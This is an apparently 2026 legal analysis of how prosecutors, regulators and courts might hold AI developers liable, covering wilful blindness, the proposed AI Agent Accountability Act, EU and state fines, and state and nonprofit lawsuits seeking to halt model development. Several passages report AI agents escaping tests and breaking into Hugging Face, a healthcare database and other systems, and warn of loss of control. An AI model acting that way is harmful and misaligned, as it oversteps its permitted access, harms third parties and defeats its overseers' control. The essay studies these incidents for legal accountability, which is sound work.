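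A prosecutor could argue instead that an agent is only a tool, and that people answer for what they do with their tools. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Treating the agents as tools prevents OpenAI from blaming them as if they were independent contractors. It attributes the act to the company but doesn't show that the company intended it, just as a driver whose brakes fail can hit a pedestrian without meaning to.

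The remaining possibility is *wilful blindness*, which courts can treat as knowledge. The defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Hugging Face could also argue this in a civil claim. OpenAI's staff had repaired the flaws they found in Artifactory before restarting the tests, which looks more like inadequate care than deliberate ignorance. The argument fits California's computer-access law better than the federal act, because the state law mostly requires knowledge, while the federal act requires intention.

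The case would be stronger for later incidents. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that California's civil complaint alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. If that is right, a developer that resumed the same kind of test without better isolation could hardly claim that it had not seen the risk. That would be strong evidence of recklessness, though it would not prove that the company intended a particular intrusion.

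The executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritise hacking cases in which someone uses AI, but it cannot change what the statute requires. British prosecutors would face a similar limit. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 leaves that question open.

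The steps states have made public so far over the break-in are civil or investigative. California has sued, Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer protection law (Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and Delaware's justice department has also served a subpoena (Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). These inquiries may also matter for criminal law. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is an offence, and it is easier to prove than an intention to hack. Prosecutors similarly charged Cruise and Boeing over what they had told regulators.

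### Florida's criminal investigation

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation into whether OpenAI shares criminal responsibility for the Florida State University shooting. Phoenix Ikner, a student, is accused of killing two people and injuring six. According to Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026), prosecutors read conversations in which he asked ChatGPT about ammunition, a gun's power at close range and when the student union was busiest. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. Survivors and victims' families are also suing OpenAI.

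Florida law treats someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, who can receive the same punishment as the person who committed it. The state has demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats to harm others or themselves, and on cooperation with the police (Scripps News' *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI, ChatGPT over FSU shooting*). These documents could show what the company knew about dangerous conversations in general.

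Knowing in general that some customers commit crimes is unlikely to make a company an accomplice. An accomplice must want the crime to happen, and Just Security uses two US prosecutions to show how hard that is to prove against a company that serves the public. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution adverts to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Two pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. Prosecutors also charged the delivery company FedEx with drug offences because it kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove intent. Unlike Backpage, which had shaped its business around the crime, FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers.

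OpenAI looks much more like FedEx. ChatGPT answers questions from hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of them innocent, and nothing published suggests that OpenAI designed it to attract killers. Florida can point out that the alleged advice was far more specific help than delivering packages. But a program wrote that advice, and unless an employee knew of the conversation and wanted the attack to succeed, nobody at the company had the required purpose. Uthmeier's remark about murder charges leaves out that a human adviser would also have to share the killer's aim.

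No charges against OpenAI had been reported by mid-November. Uthmeier brought a separate civil suit in June, and in September he said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He may be seeking them because he is not confident that the existing statute covers the shooting.

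Congress is considering a narrower offence in the GUARD Act, which a Senate committee has approved. According to Senator Hawley's office, the bill would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or others. Such a rule would punish a company for what its chatbot does, so its fairness depends heavily on what the final text requires the company to have known.

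### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reported that several senators from both parties argued for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The day after the hearing, Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

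The Hawley-Murphy bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, so a trial over a similar break-in under this rule would mainly be about whether OpenAI had isolated the models reasonably, and nobody would have to prove that it intended the access.

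"Had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are terms from negligence law. A developer could commit a federal crime by failing to notice what a careful competitor would have noticed. That closes the gap in current law, but it lets a jury convict in a field where experts have few settled standards of care, as Weil observed about civil cases. Speakers at an October panel warned against automatically assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent had done something unlawful (Keith (2026), in *Panel*). The bill avoids that assumption because it does not require intent, though some defendants may find this worse.

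The rule for *operators*, the companies or people who run an agent, is less clear. According to MeriTalk's summary, they would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. A small business that knows it is running an agent could then be guilty because of something the agent did unexpectedly. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) instead describes operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage, so prosecutors would have to prove that the business foresaw the damage. Courts would also need guidance on how to find recklessness, a human state of mind, in software.

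Hawley summed up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. In Cooter's terms, that is a price, while the prison time Murphy spoke of for the heads of AI companies is a sanction. The bill combines the two for the same failure, although not every failure that deserves damages also deserves a conviction.

The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright reviewed it on 9 November, and like the other pending bills, it will lapse when the current Congress ends. The subcommittee ended its hearing without agreement on next steps (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*), and President Trump has repeatedly opposed new AI regulation. Even if the bill became law, prosecutors could not apply it to the Hugging Face break-in, because the US Constitution forbids punishing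 people under a criminal law that did not exist when they acted.

Two House bills would instead punish companies that disobey an official order. The Frontier Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for non-compliance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would set penalties of up to $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Guilt is much easier to establish under this design, because a company that has received an order knows what it may not do, and a prosecutor only has to show that it went ahead anyway.

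### Prosecuting individual executives

A company cannot go to prison, and its shareholders ultimately pay its fines. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of a developer that risks a $100 million fine by skipping a test. Her share of the loss would be $1 million, while beating a competitor to market might be worth far more to her. The threat of prison changes that calculation because neither the company nor an insurer can serve the sentence for her. Supporters of criminal liability for executives also argue that executives decide how much to spend on safety, so punishing only the company lets the people who made the decision avoid the consequences.

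Past cases suggest that juries and prosecutors hesitate to blame those at the top for a product's failure. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, whose fuel tank had a known weakness. The jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers and instead charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be the on-call employee who advised against stopping the run. That person made the visible mistake but did not decide how isolated the test was.

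Personal liability can also make a developer less open. Executives who might go to prison have a right to remain silent, and their lawyers will probably advise them to use it. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour within weeks of the break-in, and it might have hesitated if every finding could become evidence against its officers. A rule that bases liability on what executives knew can also discourage them from looking for risks, as negligence claims can.

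Under the doctrine in *Park*, an officer cannot escape liability by staying ignorant of something it was her job to prevent, so she can be guilty without a guilty mind. Courts have tolerated this largely because the penalties were small; Park was fined $250. But in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an egg company whose products had spread salmonella. Two of the three judges considered the men at least negligent, and the third would have required proof of a guilty mind for a prison sentence.

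The argument for personal liability is strongest when the duty is specific and within the officer's control, such as obeying a shutdown order or signing a truthful incident report. It is weaker for a general duty to keep agents from misbehaving, since even the engineers may not know how to do that. Published summaries of the Hawley–Murphy bill do not describe a rule like the one in *Park*, so a prosecutor would probably have to connect the missing safeguard to a particular executive's decision, despite Murphy's remark about prison.

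### How large administrative fines can be

Administrative fines avoid much of this difficulty because the authority usually has to prove only that the company broke a rule. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models who intentionally or negligently breach their duties, give misleading information, refuse access for an evaluation, or fail to comply with a measure requested under Article 93.

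| Law | Who imposes the fine | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | A court, at the attorney general's request | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A court, at the attorney general's request | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

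California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 all rely on civil penalties. New York's legislature originally approved maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but later amendments reduced them.

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion, the EU ceiling is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, which is 400 times New York's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation. The company takes in $1.2 billion in about 11 days and $3 million in about 40 minutes. When turnover is below €500 million, the EU ceiling is a fixed €15 million, because that is more than 3% of turnover. For a small developer with a turnover of €100 million, the ceiling is 15% of turnover.

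These figures are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A company will also discount a fine by the chance of escaping it. If it expects the authority to detect one breach in ten, a $3 million fine costs it $300,000 on average. It would then save money by hiding any incident that would cost more than that to disclose. In Cooter's terms, a fine that low is a price for breaking the rule. At the same detection rate, a fine at the full EU ceiling would cost the company $120 million on average.

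State penalties can still grow if a court counts many violations. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. The law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. In OpenAI's case, how the court counts violations may therefore matter more than the penalty for each one.

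### When a fine counts as punishment

A legislature could try to avoid the protections of a criminal trial by calling a punishment an administrative fine. In *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), a case about military discipline, the European Court of Human Rights set out three criteria for deciding whether a charge is criminal: how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and how severe the possible penalty is. The classification in national law is only a starting point. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the court treated a fine of 60 German marks for a traffic offence as criminal, because the rule applied to all road users and the fine was meant to punish and deter.

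By these criteria, a fine of up to 3% of turnover is very likely criminal in nature. The Commission can still impose it without a jury or a criminal court. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a €6 million fine from a competition authority because a court could fully review the facts, the law and the amount. The AI Act gives the EU's Court of Justice the power to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Treating the fine as criminal would mainly give a developer the presumption of innocence, a limited right not to incriminate itself and protection against a second punishment.

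US courts give more weight to the legislature's label. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), a federal regulator had fined three bankers over unlawful loans and restricted them from working in banking. Prosecutors later charged them over the same loans, and the bankers objected that this would punish them twice. The Supreme Court first asked what Congress had called the penalty. If Congress had called it civil, only "the clearest proof" that it was punitive could make it criminal. Relevant factors include whether the penalty depends on a guilty state of mind and whether it is excessive for its other purposes. The Court allowed the prosecution, even though the fines were partly meant to deter.

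*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) concerns a different protection, the right to a jury trial. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before the agency's own judge. The Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a jury in federal court because the fine was designed to punish and deter, and the claim resembled a common-law fraud claim. This right applies in civil cases, so it does not raise the standard of proof to the criminal one.

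Not every safety fine triggers the right to a jury. In *Axalta Coating Systems v. FAA* (2025), a federal appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration use its own procedure to fine a company that had shipped paint in violation of hazardous materials rules, because those technical rules had no close equivalent in the common law. A federal AI agency might similarly be able to use its own procedure to fine a developer for skipping a required test, but have to go before a jury if it accused the developer of lying to investors about the result. *Jarkesy* would not directly affect penalties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the attorney general already has to go to court and the federal right to a civil jury does not bind state courts.

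### Revoking a licence, and punishing one event twice

Losing its licence could cost a developer far more than any of these fines, but courts less often see the loss as punishment. In *Hudson*, the Supreme Court observed that exclusion from an occupation has not historically been viewed as punishment. The European court reached a similar result in *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), where the authorities had revoked a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol. It called the revocation severe but not penal, because the authorities were judging whether the holder was suitable to sell alcohol.

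Whether revoking a developer's licence counts as criminal punishment can depend on the terms of the revocation, particularly in Europe. If the developer gets its licence back as soon as it has isolated its test machines, the measure protects the public. A five-year exclusion that continues after the repair is harder to justify as protection, especially if the statute allows it only for deliberate breaches. Legislators who want a quick preventive power should therefore base it on the danger and address blame in a separate procedure. The developer would still be entitled to a fair hearing, but not to a criminal trial.

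This classification also determines how many authorities can act on one event. Neither damages nor a genuinely preventive halt counts as a second punishment. In the United States, a civil penalty under *Hudson* does not usually prevent a prosecution. The federal government and a state may also prosecute the same conduct separately, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019). A developer facing several penalties can invoke the constitutional ban on excessive fines, but it must show that the amount was grossly disproportionate to the wrong.

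EU law limits repeated fines more strictly. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. While Volkswagen's appeal was pending, German prosecutors fined it €1 billion, and that decision became final first. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the Italian fine was criminal in nature regardless of its classification in Italian law, and that the German decision could block it if both concerned the same facts. Two authorities may punish the same conduct only if clear rules allow it, they pursue different aims, they coordinate their proceedings and the total is proportionate.

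If an AI agent escapes in Europe and copies personal data, its developer could face fines under both the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. The Commission and a national data protection authority would have to coordinate from the start, because otherwise the first fine to become final might bar the second. If the first fine was small, the developer could pay much less than the more serious breach deserved.

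## Lawsuits that ask a court to halt AI development

An injunction can stop a developer's training run as effectively as a regulator's order. But a regulator relies on a danger or breach described in a statute, while a plaintiff seeking an injunction must show that the developer has committed a legal wrong or is about to commit one. An injunction therefore restricts a developer's future conduct only because the developer is liable to someone.

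Since June 2026, nine US states and a coalition of campaign groups have asked courts to restrict both the development and sale of AI models. As of mid-November, no court was reported to have agreed.

### What a court requires before it orders someone to stop

US courts generally look for four things:

1. **A sufficient claim.** The claimant needs a recognised legal claim and, if the order is to apply before trial, must show that the claim is likely to succeed.
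2. **Irreparable harm.** Without the order, the claimant is likely to suffer harm that nobody can undo later.
3. **Inadequate damages.** Money would not make up for the harm.
4. **Balance of interests.** Refusing the order would do more harm than granting it, taking the public interest into account.

The second and third conditions overlap. If an agent breaks into a company and the company spends $200,000 on repairs, damages can cover the loss, but if the agent publishes patients' medical records, no payment can make them private again.

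In federal courts, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) requires a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. The test varies among states. California's courts, for example, weigh the strength of the claim and the harm together, so strong evidence of one can compensate for weaker evidence of the other.

A court can issue an order at three stages. A temporary restraining order lasts days or weeks, a preliminary injunction (Florida calls it a temporary one) normally lasts until judgment, and a permanent injunction follows a win at trial. In April 2026, Harold Kahn, a San Francisco judge, granted a restraining order against OpenAI. A woman had told him that her ex-boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked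 until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required almost no change. In March 2026, a man asked a Vermont court to stop OpenAI from altering its language model. The court denied his emergency motions the day after he filed them, according to Vermont Superior Court's *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026).

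Several of the suits against AI developers rely on *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as clean water or safe roads. A court can sometimes forbid an *anticipated nuisance* before it causes harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with permits from the state's environmental agency. Experts testified that the chemicals would escape. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, reasoning that a court need not wait for a highly probable disaster to happen. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but argued that claimants should have to prove a lower probability of harm when the potential harm is worse. His rule would suit a claim about catastrophic AI risk much better, but it appeared only in a concurring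 opinion.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, who is also running the criminal investigation into the Florida State University shooting, filed the civil case on 1 June 2026 against five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. He accuses them of promoting ChatGPT as safe, including to families, while knowing it was dangerous. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and breach of the state's consumer protection law, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Uthmeier wants damages, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

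The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies only on state law and expressly disclaims any federal claim. OpenAI moved the case to federal court anyway, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back in September. She held that state consumer claims did not become federal merely because they rested on a breach of federal law, and that federal law had not displaced them so completely as to give her jurisdiction (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). Her ruling decided only which court hears the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law defeats a particular claim.

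On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), it would require OpenAI to:

- develop new AI models only with safeguards and approval from an independent third party;
- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT;
- check users' ages properly, and get parents' verifiable consent before collecting data from anyone under 13;
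- stop marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate, and warn users of its risks each time they log in;
- stop ChatGPT from presenting itself as having feelings, consciousness or the capacity to think, which includes using the first person;
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Only the first of these would restrict development. The others concern a product already on sale, and a judge could grant some or all of them while refusing the first.

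Uthmeier argues that he does not have to prove irreparable harm or the inadequacy of damages, two of the four usual conditions for an injunction. On his reading of Florida law, when the state enforces a statute that expressly authorises injunctions, as the consumer protection law does, it only has to show that it is likely to win.

But the lighter test comes from a trade practices statute. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, the obvious remedy is an order to stop misleading them. Training a new model internally doesn't deceive anyone, so Uthmeier would have to persuade the judge that it is an *unfair* practice, or rely on public nuisance, which fits the danger better but may require the full test. The statute also excludes claims for personal injury or death, so OpenAI can argue that it does not cover the shooting or the suicides.

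The day Florida filed the motion, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the training pause the company had announced three days earlier, and said OpenAI wanted to work with Florida on rules for the whole industry, not just one company. The pause weakens the case for urgency, since a judge may see little point in forbidding what has already stopped. But US courts are wary of that defence because a defendant who stops voluntarily can start again once the case is over. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that OpenAI would decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume, while Florida wants an outsider to approve them.

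Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. If OpenAI agreed, the judge could make the pause binding. OpenAI was not reported to have accepted, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### Eight more states and a limit on self-improving models

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat and the other seven are Republicans. All eight allege that OpenAI misled residents about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by endangering their health. They say ChatGPT's agreeable design reinforces delusions, encourages self-harm and has helped users plan violence. Texas sued OpenAI later that month under the state's consumer protection law, according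 to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

The eight states want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) adds that they want the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that some want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly took unlawfully from minors. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack.

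Eight US states suing OpenAI want courts to bar it from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values (Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026)). This demand goes well beyond consumer protection. It would work like a licensing condition, with the burden of proof on OpenAI.

A judge would struggle to apply the condition. "Improve themselves" could mean a model that rewrites its own weights without human help, or one that writes some of the code for its successor. There is no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with human values, and people disagree about what those values are. Eight courts could also interpret the condition differently, and in practice OpenAI would have to follow the strictest interpretation, because training a separate frontier model for each state would be impractical.

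Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, defended the suits by citing Congress's inaction. He said more than 150 AI bills had been introduced and most had not even had a committee vote, so waiting for a national solution would be "foolish" (HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026)). That is a good reason to enforce existing consumer law against a chatbot that harms children, but a weaker reason to ask a judge to set the terms on which a company may do research, a kind of decision Congress has so far declined to make.

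### The campaign groups' suit against five developers

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. They are asking the court to stop the five companies from developing or releasing new models. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team, which also includes a lawyer from LASST. That group had earlier sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, seeking an end to unauthorised access to computers.

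The complaint opens with the Hugging Face break-in and four later incidents, in which agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The groups then quote the defendants' leaders at length and argue that the companies don't understand their models and can't reliably control them, and that the models will only become more capable.

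The groups say that developing uncontrollable models is a public nuisance because it endangers public health and interferes with people's use of their property, including computer systems. California's Unfair Competition Law gives them a way to ask for an injunction. It forbids unlawful business practices, which can include practices that breach other laws, and lets a court stop anyone who engages in one or "proposes to engage" in one.

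The groups could have sued for public nuisance directly, but California allows a private claimant to do that only if the nuisance caused it a different kind of injury from the general public's. The Unfair Competition Law instead requires the claimant to have lost money or property. It doesn't provide damages, but that matters little to groups that want AI development to stop.

California's courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The groups similarly stress what the developers know. Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend public nuisance law to making and selling lawful products. OpenAI made a similar argument in an earlier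 Hawaii case, saying that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product (MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025)).

It is unclear how long the freeze would last. Phil Aroneanu, the head of Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants it to continue until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. A court could perhaps judge the first condition with expert help, but the second is a political aim, and no witness could testify that the companies had met it.

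### Standing

*Standing* is the right to bring a particular claim. An attorney general can enforce a state's consumer law without having been injured, but a private claimant usually needs an injury to sue. Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident with a law degree, asked the US District Court for the District of Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted certain safety measures. Hunt argued that expertise in AI safety created a personal stake, but the court disagreed and dismissed the claims for lack of standing in September 2025 (*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025)). It allowed Hunt to amend four of the five claims, and in October Hunt filed an amended complaint with a new request for an injunction.

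The four groups have a better argument. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from each company's models (Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*). In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted such a loss under the Unfair Competition Law. A doctors' association had spent staff time helping members respond to an insurer's policy, and the court counted that time as lost money or property because the association had not spent it on the lawsuit itself. Federal courts have become stricter about such claims, so the groups probably chose a California court deliberately.

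The companies can answer that some of these groups campaign about AI as part of their normal work. This objection is strongest against the Alliance for Secure AI, which would presumably have worked on AI risk whatever the defendants did. Heat Initiative, a child safety group, can more plausibly say that work on AI has displaced its other projects. It would still need to show that particular companies caused its spending, and a general increase in public worry about AI would not be enough.

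### Imminent harm and the developers' own warnings

The evidence of past harm is solid but mostly concerns modest damage, while the evidence of catastrophe consists largely of predictions. Based on the past incidents alone, a judge could order better isolation of test machines, which would do much to prevent similar incidents. To justify a freeze on new models, the claimants need the judge to accept the predictions too.

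Plaintiffs can argue that the predictions are already coming true in a small way, since agents have escaped from tests and attacked strangers' systems. In August 2026, several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that its products and its inability to control them "may" pose "an imminent risk of substantial and ..." (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The word "may" is a reason for caution, because the states were asking OpenAI to preserve documents and had not yet investigated.

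As in *Hornbeck*, the drilling case, the evidence may not cover everyone the order would bind. The four later incidents in the complaint's opening pages involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a judge could decide that the claim is strong enough against those two companies but too weak against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

The claimants hope to fill these gaps with the developers' own statements. Courts normally exclude *hearsay*, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says, but they can admit a party's own words against it. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, wrote that month that rapid progress in AI might very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of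 control. He called the risk "meaningful" and did not expect OpenAI to reduce it to an acceptable level on its current course (WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026)).

Christiano's remark is some of the better evidence because it is recent, concerns OpenAI in particular and comes from someone with access to the company, though OpenAI could dispute that he was speaking for it. Florida and the nonprofit groups also cite older or vaguer statements. Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world was most likely a joke, as Hunt concedes in *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* (written for Scientific American and reposted by Today Headline). Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" covers the whole future of AI, whereas a court would need something closer to the probability that Anthropic's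 next model will cause a disaster.

Even so, 25% is a remarkable number for a defendant to volunteer. It would fall short of the "highly probable" harm in *Wilsonville*, but it might be more than enough under Justice Ryan's rule. According to the groups' complaint, Anthropic has also told investors that an AI catastrophe could cause losses too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. If that is right, damages would be inadequate because nobody could pay them. The statement comes from a share registration document, in which companies routinely list the worst that could happen, so it is better evidence of the loss's possible size than of its likelihood.

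Florida goes further and treats the warnings as consent. Uthmeier calls this a rare case in which the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction, as Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports. He also says they asked the government to "tie them to the mast", which overstates their request. Altman has supported slowing down together with competitors, and an order against OpenAI alone would let the others overtake it. The nonprofit suit partly avoids this objection by naming five companies.

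Using companies' own warnings as evidence in these lawsuits, as in negligence claims, gives companies a reason to be less candid about risk. Securities law limits how much a company selling shares to the public can withhold, because it must disclose serious risks.

### Reach beyond the state, and supervision

Tom's Hardware points out that the Florida provision behind the motion makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", but OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A court with authority over a company can sometimes control what it does elsewhere, but the Supreme Court warned in *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not punish a company in order to change conduct that is lawful in other states. Florida can reply that a model trained in California reaches millions of Floridians as soon as OpenAI releases it. An order forbidding OpenAI to offer new models in Florida without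 outside approval would be legally safer because it would apply only within the state, but it would not restrict training.

The San Francisco court is better placed to order a halt, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California. But its order would not bind developers in other countries or American companies outside the lawsuit. The groups can argue that stopping five of the leading developers would slow the most dangerous work, and that a court never has to solve a whole problem before it stops one wrongdoer. These arguments are weaker if any developer could cause the catastrophe, since a sixth company might take the lead.

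Supervision is harder still, because the court would have to decide which safeguards were sufficient when a company asked to restart, or claimed that an update to an old model was not a new one. Florida's motion leaves that decision mostly to an unnamed third party. Some orders are easier to supervise. A judge can easily check whether one ChatGPT account is locked, and a complete freeze on large training runs might also be fairly simple to monitor, because such runs need enormous numbers of chips.

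Courts have appointed experts to handle technical supervision. The 2002 judgment in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft set up a committee of three specialists with access to the company's source code, and the arrangement lasted until 2011. A court supervising an AI developer could appoint a similar panel. But Microsoft's committee enforced terms that the company and the government had largely agreed on, while experts at an AI developer would have to judge safety without settled standards.

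A California judge may also refuse to take on the task. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court declined to enforce minimum nursing hours through the Unfair Competition Law because it would have had to do the work of the state's health department. The groups can answer that no California agency has the power to halt a frontier model, so the court has no agency to defer to. OpenAI will probably say this shows that the legislature chose not to create that power. In Hawaii, it argued that a court could not decide Hunt's claims without balancing society's competing interests.

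### A court's halt compared with a regulator's

| | Regulator's halt | Court's halt |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | The companies named in the order, or a whole industry under a general rule | The defendants, and people who knowingly help them disobey |
| **How it can be changed** | The authority can amend or lift it if the statute allows | A judge can amend it, usually after a change in the facts or the law; an appeals court can overturn it |
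| **Who is accountable** | Officials, to the government and the legislature | The judge, through published reasons and appeals; an elected attorney general, to voters; a private group, mainly to its own board and donors |
| **Who pays if it was wrong** | Usually the developer | Before trial, often a private claimant, up to a sum the judge sets |

The security requirement in the last row could decide the nonprofit case in practice. A California judge who grants an injunction before trial must normally require a private claimant to provide security for the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be unjustified. A freeze could cost the five companies billions of dollars, far more than the nonprofits could guarantee. The nonprofits could ask the judge to set a low amount, or wait for a permanent injunction after trial, which requires no such security but might take years. The rules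 generally exempt states from this requirement.

A regulator can also adjust its order as it learns more, for example by letting one company restart after an inspection. To change a court's order, someone has to file a motion and the other side has to have time to respond. A private group that sues can drop its case or settle on terms that suit it, even though the outcome affects millions of people who never chose it to represent them.

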